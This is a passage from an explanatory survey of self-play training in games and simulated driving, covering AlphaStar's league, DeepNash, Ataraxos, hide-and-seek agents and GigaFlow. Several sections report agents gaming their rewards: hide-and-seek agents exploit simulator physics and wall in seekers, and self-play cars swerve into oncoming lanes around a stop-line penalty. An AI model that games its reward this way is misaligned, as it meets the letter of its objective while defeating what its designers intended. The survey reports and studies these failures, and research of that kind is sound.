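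This argument calls for caution because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The programs that researchers have attacked also share a training method, so finding the same weakness in them is partly one result repeated. Timbers and colleagues beat a separate program, DeepMind's own copy of AlphaZero, in 90 percent of games without search and 65 percent with 800 simulations, but that program also learned through self-play. Poker programs that have beaten professionals use a different method, designed to approach an equilibrium. Training against a varied population of opponents might also make programs less vulnerable.

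The experiments also favour the attacker, because the victim stays frozen while the adversary can play any number of games against it. A company, by contrast, can update its system or block a user who keeps probing it. But restricting access would not be enough, because an attacker can practise on an open program and use the strategy elsewhere, as the expert on the Go server did.

Research on other tasks also supports the finding that a defence needs new attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences for reinforcement-learning agents and tested each against 432 attackers, which used the same method with different settings. The 5 percent of settings that worked best against one defence overlapped little with the 5 percent that worked best against another. A developer who reuses the attackers that worked best on an older system may therefore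 miss a new system's different weaknesses and conclude that it is safe.

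## StarCraft and Stratego, where no single strategy beats all others

Playing against copies of themselves left Go programs with a weakness that rarely came up in their own games, even though newer versions generally beat older ones. Self-play may not produce even that steady improvement in the video game StarCraft II and the board game Stratego. Both have clear rules for who wins, but nearly every plan has a counter-plan, and the players hide their plans from each other.

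### Why the latest copy is a poor opponent

A game is *non-transitive* if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and attack each other's bases in real time. To simplify, suppose a player can attack early, build defences, or spend everything on economic growth. An early attack beats growth, because the growing player has no army yet. Defence beats the early attack. Growth beats defence, because the defender spent resources on fortifications while the other player built a larger economy.

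A learner that starts with early attacks and trains only against its latest copy will learn to defend, then to expand its economy, then to attack early again. Each version beats the one before, so the results look like steady progress, but after three rounds the learner has returned to its original strategy.

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all past ones. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against the record of its own moves, starting with rock. The best reply to one rock is paper. Against a record of one rock and one paper, paper scores an average of 0.5 and scissors 0, so the learner plays paper again. Paper and scissors now score equally well. If the learner always breaks ties by switching moves, it then plays three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. After 9 moves the record has 4 rocks, 2 papers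 and 3 scissors, and an opponent playing the best reply would win an average of 1/9 of a point per round against it. After 90 moves the counts are 31, 29 and 30, and the opponent would win only 1/90.

In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't cover the learner's latest strategy, which in this example is always a single predictable move. It also requires every reply to be a true best response, which a neural network can only approximate in a game as large as StarCraft II.

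### AlphaStar's league

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the highest league of human StarCraft II players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a game with about 10^26 possible actions at each step, in which the program can't see most of what the opponent is doing. A typical game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. The main reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

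Self-play from random moves finds new strategies too slowly in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units, for example, will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it will use them badly. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to discover a precise sequence of thousands of steps. AlphaStar therefore began by learning to imitate people, first from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, then from 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The reinforcement learning that followed penalized the agents for moving away from the imitation policy, and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game.

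To avoid cycles, Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents together and regularly added frozen copies of them to a *league* of opponents. StarCraft II has three races with different units, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| Agent | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy to the league | Returns to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
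| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions if it rarely wins | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of copies, at random |

The main agents are the ones meant to play people. A main exploiter looks for flaws in them and can be useless against other opponents, much like the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo. Here, though, the main agents keep learning, and they have to keep beating the exploiter because a frozen copy of it stays in the league. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Resetting exploiters to the imitation policy encourages them to find a different weakness next time. By the end of training,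 the league had almost 900 players.

### Choosing whom to play

Fictitious play draws past opponents with equal probability, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar uses *prioritised fictitious self-play* instead. If an agent wins a share x of its games against an opponent, that opponent gets the weight

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, the weight is the squared chance of losing. A second rule, x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength, and AlphaStar uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

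| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

Prioritising matters most when a dangerous strategy is rare. Suppose an agent wins 95 percent of games against 899 past players but only 10 percent against one exploiter. With equal probabilities, it would meet the exploiter in about 0.1 percent of its games, so those losses would have little effect on its training. With squared weights, it would meet the exploiter in 26 percent of its games. That could correct a blind spot like KataGo's, but only if an exploiter finds it.

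### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment, with one race, one map and 10 billion training steps. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test players. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Win rate against hardest past version |
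|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the latest copy gave agents almost as high an Elo rating as the mixture did. But agents trained against the latest copy typically lost more often than they won against at least one of their predecessors. Agents trained with fictitious play forgot less but learned much more slowly.

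Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6 percent to 35 and then 62 percent. Human games made an even larger difference. With no human data, the agent's rating was 149, well below the game's built-in "elite" opponent at 603. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning starting from imitation reached 1,020. The penalty for leaving the imitation policy raised the rating to 1,400, and rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1,540.

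The full league also contained the kind of cycle it was meant to handle. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios of players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70 percent of games. About 3 million of these trios included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of the difference is because nine of the twelve agents in training were exploiters. But newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, which suggests that their training did not go in circles.

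On Battle.net, the game's official online service, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 active European players with each race. A version trained only by imitation ranked above 84 percent. The final version played only 30 games with each race, against people who did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't directly measure how vulnerable it is to repeated exploitation. The training records are encouraging, since main exploiters did worse against the main agents over time and the main agents improved against 17 strategies kept out of their training. But KataGo lost to a newly trained adversary even after it had learned to beat every adversary it trained against.

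OpenAI Five, another program of the same period, beat a professional team at Dota 2, a two-team video game, and won 99.4 percent of its games against online players. It depended on hand-written rewards as well as competition, and it played with simplified rules and a limited choice of characters.

### Why hidden information calls for random play

Stratego is a war game on a 10-by-10 board. Each player arranges 40 pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent. When two pieces meet, the players reveal their ranks, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. Capturing the opponent's Flag wins the game.

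A small bluffing game shows why a good player has to be unpredictable. One player has a piece, hidden from the opponent, that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The player can advance it towards a valuable enemy piece or leave it in place. If the piece stays, nobody scores. If it advances and the opponent retreats, the player gains 1 point. If the opponent attacks instead, the player gains 2 points with a strong piece and loses 2 with a weak one. The strong piece should always advance, so the player only has to decide how often to bluff with the weak one.

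| Weak piece advances | Opponent's best reply to an advance | Player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Retreat | 0.50 |
| One time in three | Either | 0.67 |
| Always | Attack | 0 |

The best bluffing rate is one in three, and the opponent's best response is to attack one advance in three. Against that response, the weak piece averages zero whether it advances or stays. A search that picks the move with the highest value would find a tie, and the two values wouldn't show how often to bluff. The value of advancing the strong piece also depends on how often the player would have bluffed with a weak one, because that determines whether the opponent attacks. A program therefore can't work out a move's value from the real position alone.

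Poker programs deal with this by reasoning about every hand a player might hold. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation these methods require grows with the amount of hidden information. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, whereas Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces.

### DeepNash and the moving reference

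DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), used a modified learning rule instead of search or a league. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash played against itself and received an extra reward for keeping its move probabilities close to those of a reference policy. After a fixed number of training steps, the current policy became the new reference and the process repeated. Training ended when the reference stopped changing.

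The xy game, in which simultaneous steps spiral away from the solution at (0, 0), shows why this helps. Give each player a penalty for moving away from a reference point (x₀, y₀), so that the function becomes

f(x, y) = xy + ½(x − x₀)² − ½(y − y₀)²

where x still minimises and y maximises. With the reference at (1, 0) and steps of 0.1, the players now spiral inwards and come to rest at (0.5, 0.5). This is the solution of the altered game, not the original one. But if they make (0.5, 0.5) the new reference and start again, they come to rest at (0, 0.5), and after that at (−0.25, 0.25). Each change of reference reduces the distance to the true solution by a factor of about 0.71, so ten of them leave about 3 percent of it. At (0, 0) itself the reference no longer moves.

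DeepNash's policy is a neural network, so this argument doesn't guarantee that it reached an equilibrium. It won 97.1 percent of 800 games against other Stratego programs and 84 percent of its games against people on the Gravon website, where it ranked third. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, consider the Gravon result weak. Most strong players had left the site by then, and those who remained did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, against which they could safely try the same trick again. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

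### Ataraxos

In October 2026, Ars Technica reported that Ataraxos, a Stratego program built by Sokota and colleagues at four American universities, had beaten four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws. The match took place before the August 2025 world championship. Visitors to that championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

Ataraxos also learns from random play by competing with itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. The learning rule makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected, with two restraints. One penalises large changes from the policy that played the latest games. The other penalises distance from a policy that moves at random, with the weight

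0.05 / n^0.3

where n counts the rounds of training. Over the roughly 42,000 rounds of the final run, this weight fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. DeepNash moved its reference, while Ataraxos keeps the reference fixed and gradually weakens its pull.

The learning steps have to shrink too, as the xy game shows. Fix the reference at (1, 0) and multiply both penalties by a small number η. The players settle at a distance of about η from the true solution, so a weaker pull gives a more accurate result. But they spiral inwards only if their steps are smaller than about 2η. Steps of 0.1 therefore work when η = 0.1, but make the players spiral outwards when η = 0.01. Sokota and colleagues cut the learning rate of Ataraxos's move network by a factor of 20 during training. The program remained underdeveloped when they weakened the pull too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved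 quickly at first, then lost its variety of play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

After self-play, a separate *belief network* learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play games supply the right answers, because the program knows where both sides put everything. Before each move in a match, the program

1. samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network,
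2. plays out about 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, with the move network playing both sides, and
3. averages the network's forecasts at the end of these lines to get a value for each legal move, from −1 to 1.

It then draws its move at random from adjusted probabilities:

new probability ∝ (network's probability)^0.91 × (random policy's probability)^0.09 × e^(value / 0.022)

Suppose the network and the random policy each give two moves the same probability, and the search values one of them 0.02 higher, or one percentage point in the chance of winning. The program is then 2.5 times as likely to play the better move as the other. It still plays both, so the opponent can't be sure which is coming.

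The experiments suggest that the belief network plays a smaller role than Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) claims. That post, which summarises the Ars Technica article, calls the network the program's key advantage.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes a randomly playing opponent when guessing the pieces | 2,148 |
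| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Search without the pull towards the network's own probabilities | 1,733 |

The belief network adds about 70 points, with wide margins of error. The whole search adds 123, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of games against the version without it. Most of the strength therefore comes from self-play. A version for Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21 even without search, and by 31 to 14 with it. Search can also weaken play, as the last row of the table shows. When it isn't kept close to the network's probabilities, it exploits quirks in its own move network that other opponents don't share.

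Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000, including the belief network. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

Niemeijer's match partly tested whether Ataraxos could be exploited. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him for each win or draw. His single win suggests that Ataraxos has no weakness that an expert can easily find in 20 games. They also played saved versions of the program against one another and found that later ones generally beat earlier ones, so there was little sign of cycling. But they don't report training a new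 opponent against the frozen program, which is how Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses. Such an opponent could target the search, which interprets every move as if Ataraxos had played it and so could be misled about the hidden pieces by an opponent with very different habits. Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with some of its units randomly switched off, partly to help it cope with unfamiliar play.

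### Many opponents or a damped learning rule

Recent work casts some doubt on whether either remedy is always necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game with hidden information, using what they call plain self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. The program led all ten weekly rankings during two months of online play and beat the two strongest humans. It consistently played better with a running average of its network's parameters than with the latest ones. Ataraxos also uses such an average. The averaging resembles fictitious play, but fictitious play averages strategies, and its guarantee doesn't apply to an average of network parameters.

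| Program | Protection against cycles | Training hardware | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | League of almost 900 players | 12 agents, each on 32 Google processors for 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| DeepNash | Pull towards a moving reference | 1,024 Google processor nodes for 2 to 3 months | 42 wins in 50 online games, later 19–9 at a championship |
| Ataraxos | Weakening pull towards random play, smaller steps | 16 GPUs for 7 days, then 4 for 4 days | 15–1 with 4 draws against the top player |
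| Generals.io program | Averaged parameters | 4 GPUs for 7 days | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

A league uses much of its computation on opponents by design. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents existed only to provide opposition, so three-quarters of its processors were not training the agents that played people. A damped rule needs no extra agents. But DeepNash also used a damped rule, and it cost hundreds of times as much as Ataraxos on the same game, so the damped rule can't explain most of the difference in cost. Ataraxos gained a great deal from a fast simulator and from training only on the quarter or fewer of moves that seemed to matter most, which made each round about 2.5 times as fast and improved its play.

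In theory, a damped rule has the advantage that its latest policy can approach the equilibrium, while fictitious play guarantees this only for the average of all its past policies. Playing that average in a league would require storing hundreds of networks and drawing one at random before each game. AlphaStar's main agents play with a single current network, so the guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply to them. Damped rules also lose their theoretical guarantee when large neural networks approximate the policies.

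The experiments don't cleanly separate the two approaches either. AlphaStar's penalty for leaving the imitation policy resembles the pull in DeepNash and Ataraxos. Vinyals and colleagues added the penalty to keep the agents exploring a variety of human strategies, but it may also have damped cycles. It raised the rating by 380 points, compared with 284 for all the exploiters. A designer could combine a damped rule with a few exploiters, which would look for weaknesses that self-play never reaches. Neither Vinyals and colleagues nor Sokota and colleagues compared a league with a damped rule on the same game using the same amount of compute. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so another team could train an attacker against a frozen Ataraxos.

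## Skills that agents learn from competition in simulated worlds

The Go, StarCraft and Stratego programs trained for games that people already wanted to win. Researchers also set up contests whose results don't matter in themselves, because agents may learn useful skills while trying to win, such as keeping their balance, using tools or driving through traffic.

The skills that agents learn from competition are hard to reward one by one. A designer training a simulated wrestler can award points for standing, approaching the opponent and pushing, but must then decide how much each is worth, and a wrestler that already earns all the points gets no reward for improving further. In a contest, the designer only has to reward winning. Each side's improvement makes the task harder for the other, so the designer doesn't have to write harder tasks. Researchers call this an *automatic curriculum*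 because, like a school curriculum, it gets harder as the learners progress.

### Simulated wrestlers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in contests that included sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. A wrestler wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. If they draw, both get −1,000.

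An untrained body almost never wins by twitching at random, so at first this reward teaches it nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a temporary reward for basic movement and faded it out:

reward at each step = α × movement reward + (1 − α) × result of the contest

Agents are rewarded for the result of a match only at its last step, and α, the weight on the movement reward, falls steadily to zero over the first 10 to 15 percent of training. To test how much the movement reward contributed, other agents were trained with it throughout. They lost clearly to the agents whose movement reward had been phased out. Among the agents that kept it, the wrestlers had learned to stand up and move to the centre of the ring, and one footballer carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

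The choice of opponents mattered too. When both players trained only against each other's latest version, one could get so far ahead early on that the other never recovered. Humanoid wrestlers that trained against versions from the second half of the training history won 63 percent of their bouts against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that trained against only the latest version won 25 percent. For the ants, drawing opponents from the whole history worked best. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because even an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over at once and so is a useless opponent.

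Some of the skill learned from wrestling carried over to a task without an opponent. In a simulated wind that it had never experienced, a humanoid trained to wrestle stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, while one trained only to walk lasted 179. In a wind three times as strong, the averages were 123 and 95. But Gleave and colleagues later beat these same wrestlers with adversarial policies, so their resistance to shoves and wind did not protect them from an opponent that behaved strangely.

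### Six stages of hide-and-seek

A larger experiment at OpenAI produced a much longer curriculum. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Agents can move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, nobody scores and the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

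At every later step, the hiders get 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both.

| Stage | Team | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
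| 3 | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Lock every box before building | Later still |

These rewards would have been difficult to write in advance. Points for moving ramps out of reach would have been useless before the seekers learned to climb the ramps, and insufficient by the fifth stage. Baker and colleagues themselves expected the fourth stage to be the last.

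The hiders also learned to divide the work, although each received only the team's reward. They often fetched separate boxes when building a shelter. When preparing for seekers who ride on boxes, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

This sequence depended on the design of the world and the training setup as well as on simple rules. All six stages appeared in worlds with random walls, but when Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, the agents did not get past the second. Agents trained with a quarter of the usual data per update did not reach the fourth stage. When the network that estimates future scores was not given information about objects hidden from the agents, the agents did not get past ramps within the same computing budget.

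### Testing the skills on other tasks

A hide-and-seek score depends on the opponents, so Baker and colleagues also replaced the last layer of trained agents' networks and trained the agents further on five new tasks. They compared the results with starting from scratch and with starting from agents that had earned rewards for reaching situations they had rarely seen.

| Task | Result after hide-and-seek training |
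|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than after exploration training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, reached slightly later |

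The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are tied to the situations of hide-and-seek, and that further training can therefore reuse the networks' perception more easily than the agents' behavior. Tests of agents from each of the six stages support this. Agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning, which depends on memory and navigation. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage did about as well as later ones, though they had never used a tool.

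A long series of new strategies is therefore weak evidence of general ability. The wrestlers' wind test was more encouraging, but withstanding a gust resembles sumo much more than placing boxes on marked sites resembles hiding.

### A simple reward in an imperfect simulator

Seekers can ride on boxes because of a shortcut in the simulator, which lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. An object they are holding moves with them, so a seeker can stand on a box, hold it and push itself forward, carrying the box along. Agents also exploited small errors in the physics, and some hiders fled the area altogether, shielding themselves with boxes. The rules deduct 10 points from agents that go too far outside an 18-metre square.

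Competition gives the losing team a reason to counter such tricks, but not to restore realistic physics. The hiders responded by locking every box, a precaution that makes sense only if seekers can ride on them. A trick that works in the simulator can therefore shape the skills of both sides.

The agents could also behave in ways the designers didn't intend without exploiting any error. In a variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy worked very well under the rules, but it didn't produce the building skills the researchers wanted.

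Hide-and-seek differs from Go, where the rules define the exact game that people want the program to win. A simulator usually stands in for another world, so a strategy can win every simulated contest and still be useless outside the simulator.

### An adversary that builds worlds

An opponent can also design the world in which the learner trains. Suppose a learner has to find a goal in a maze. Blocks placed at random rarely form anything like a maze, so they provide little practice. But an adversary that earns points whenever the learner fails will wall off the goal, and the learner can't improve by practicing on a maze that is impossible to solve.

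Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, address this with a method called PAIRED, which adds a second agent. The second agent tries the same world as the learner, and the adversary receives the difference between their scores, known as the *regret*:

regret = second agent's score − learner's score

In the following example, reaching the goal is worth up to 1 point, and slower routes earn less.

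| World | Second agent | Learner | Reward for a purely hostile adversary | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: the goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial: an empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Useful: one wall to walk around | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Harder: a long maze | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

A purely hostile adversary receives the negative of the learner's score, so no world gives it a higher reward than the impossible one. An adversary rewarded with regret gets zero for both the impossible and the trivial world. Its best choice is the single wall, which gives a higher reward than the long maze because the second agent finishes it faster. The adversary therefore tends to choose the easiest world that the second agent can solve and the learner can't. Once the learner also scores 0.80 in the single-wall world, the regret there falls to zero and the long maze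 becomes the best choice.

In each round of PAIRED,

1. the adversary places the starting point, the goal and the blocks,
2. both agents try the world several times,
3. the program estimates the regret as the second agent's best score minus the learner's average, and
4. training moves the adversary and the second agent towards higher regret, and the learner towards lower regret.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the learner, the adversary and the second agent reach an equilibrium in which the latter two are jointly playing their best response, the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training may not reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate also depends on what the second agent has learned. If neither the learner nor the second agent can yet solve a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

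In mazes designed by a person, learners trained with PAIRED did much better than those trained by other methods, but they still failed most of the time. In one maze, Labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for learners trained with a purely hostile adversary and none for those trained on random worlds. In another, called Maze, the figures were 18 percent, none and none. PAIRED has since influenced research on driving. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a teacher model can learn to create driving scenes that are hard for a student but still solvable.

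### Cars that learn from traffic made of copies

The strongest evidence outside games comes from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) presented GigaFlow, a system in which one neural network controls up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians on the same streets. The paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports training the network on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, about 9,500 years of experience, without any recordings of human drivers. Training took under ten days on a computer with eight GPUs and cost under $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

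Drivers compete for the same gaps in traffic, though driving isn't a zero-sum game because both drivers lose in a crash. The curriculum still works in much the same way. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, which creates harder situations without manual design. In one GigaFlow test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a motorway to merge into one. After a billion steps of training, only cars on the side nearest the open lane got through, but after 100 billion, all cars did so reliably.

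The finished policy beat systems that other teams had built for each of three standard driving tests.

| Test | GigaFlow | Best earlier specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, short scenes from recorded traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, short scenes from recorded traffic | 99.16 | 94.3 |

All scores are out of 100. GigaFlow had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, so the other two tests give better evidence that it can drive in new places. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In most of the others, another simulated car swerved into it or the scene began with a collision already under way.

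They also report an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, and cite for comparison about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. The comparison is weak evidence of how safe the policy would be on real roads, because every other car in the test ran the same policy, with settings that favoured safety.

### How much the designers still had to specify

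GigaFlow's reward, described as minimalistic, has nine terms: reaching the destination, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, red lights and time. Each driver receives its own random weights for many of these terms, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. A driver can't see the others' weights, so it has to cope with all these driving styles.

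The designers also had to anticipate how the drivers would respond to the rules, so they capped red lights at ten seconds during training. Suppose a reward loses 1 percent of its value for every 0.3-second step of delay, reaching the destination earns 1 point, and running a red light carries a penalty of 0.5. Waiting ten seconds lowers the value of arriving by about 0.28, which is less than the penalty, but waiting a minute lowers it by about 0.87, so running the light scores higher. Short lights kept cautious drivers from learning to run them, and the finished policy still waited at longer ones in the tests.

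As the driving improved, errors in the simulator caused a growing share of the remaining accidents. Some map files had gaps in the road less than a millimetre wide, and a car passing over one counted as having left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the accidents and fixed the bugs they found.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used the same approach as GigaFlow to train two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system on real roads. The policy that was better at finishing routes scored 29, 17 and 23 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 93, 99 and 92 for GigaFlow. The Tartu policy had about a tenth as many parameters as GigaFlow, only 57 years of driving experience, and no training on CARLA's maps. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't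 refute the GigaFlow result, but it does show that self-play alone doesn't guarantee it.

One failure was a clear case of reward hacking. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane that entered the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team examined. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators defined running a red light differently.

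The cars also developed their own right-of-way rules. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which a car on a side road was supposed to give way to one on the main road. There were no collisions, but in 59 percent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one case. Cars that share a policy can avoid each other under almost any convention because they all follow the same one, but a person who relies on having right of way doesn't follow the cars' convention.

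### Adding human driving to self-play

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, try to correct such conventions without writing a reward for each one. Their cars earn 1 point for reaching a destination and lose 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. A separate model first learns by behavioural cloning from a small set of human drives. Self-play then minimises

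usual training loss + λ × average distance between the human model's choices and the policy's

where λ sets how strongly the human model pulls on the policy. The average covers the situations that the policy itself gets into, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the human model brakes before a narrow gap with probability 0.8 and drives on with probability 0.2. A policy that brakes half the time has a distance of about 0.19. One that brakes only 5 percent of the time has a distance of about 1.9, so the penalty is ten times as large.

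Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among recorded cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which repeated their original movements.

| Training | Human driving used for imitation | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human model | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human model | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
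| Self-play with human model | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with human model | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. In a separate comparison of crash severity, the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23 to 2 percent. The cars also took longer to finish a scene, an average of 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. A reward that shrinks with delay encourages cars to arrive as soon as possible, even though people are usually content to arrive on time.

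Cars left the road about twice as often with the human model as without it. The figure of 30 minutes also leaves out some of the human data. The starting positions and destinations for self-play came from recorded traffic too, so people had indirectly chosen the situations in which the cars practised. Recorded road users also can't react to the cars. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 2.1 to 2.8 percent, though some of those collisions were hard to avoid because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

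*SPACeR* (2025) uses human data differently. During self-play, a large model of human driving rewards the cars for behaving like people. *TerraZero* argues against imitation because it ties a policy to the recorded behaviour and limits what self-play can discover. That is a drawback for handling emergencies that no recording contains, but at an ordinary junction the familiar convention is usually the safe one. Hand-written rewards are the other option, but they aren't always available. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for crossing a junction on red, which would close the loophole at the stop line, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way.

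Most of these systems also receive the exact positions of nearby objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that learn from simulated camera images. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving, instead of treating them all as versions of one vehicle. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the truck company PlusAI says it uses self-play to prepare trucks for rare combinations of events. Good results in a simulator don't establish how any of these policies would behave among people who can respond to them.

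### Robots that play football and box

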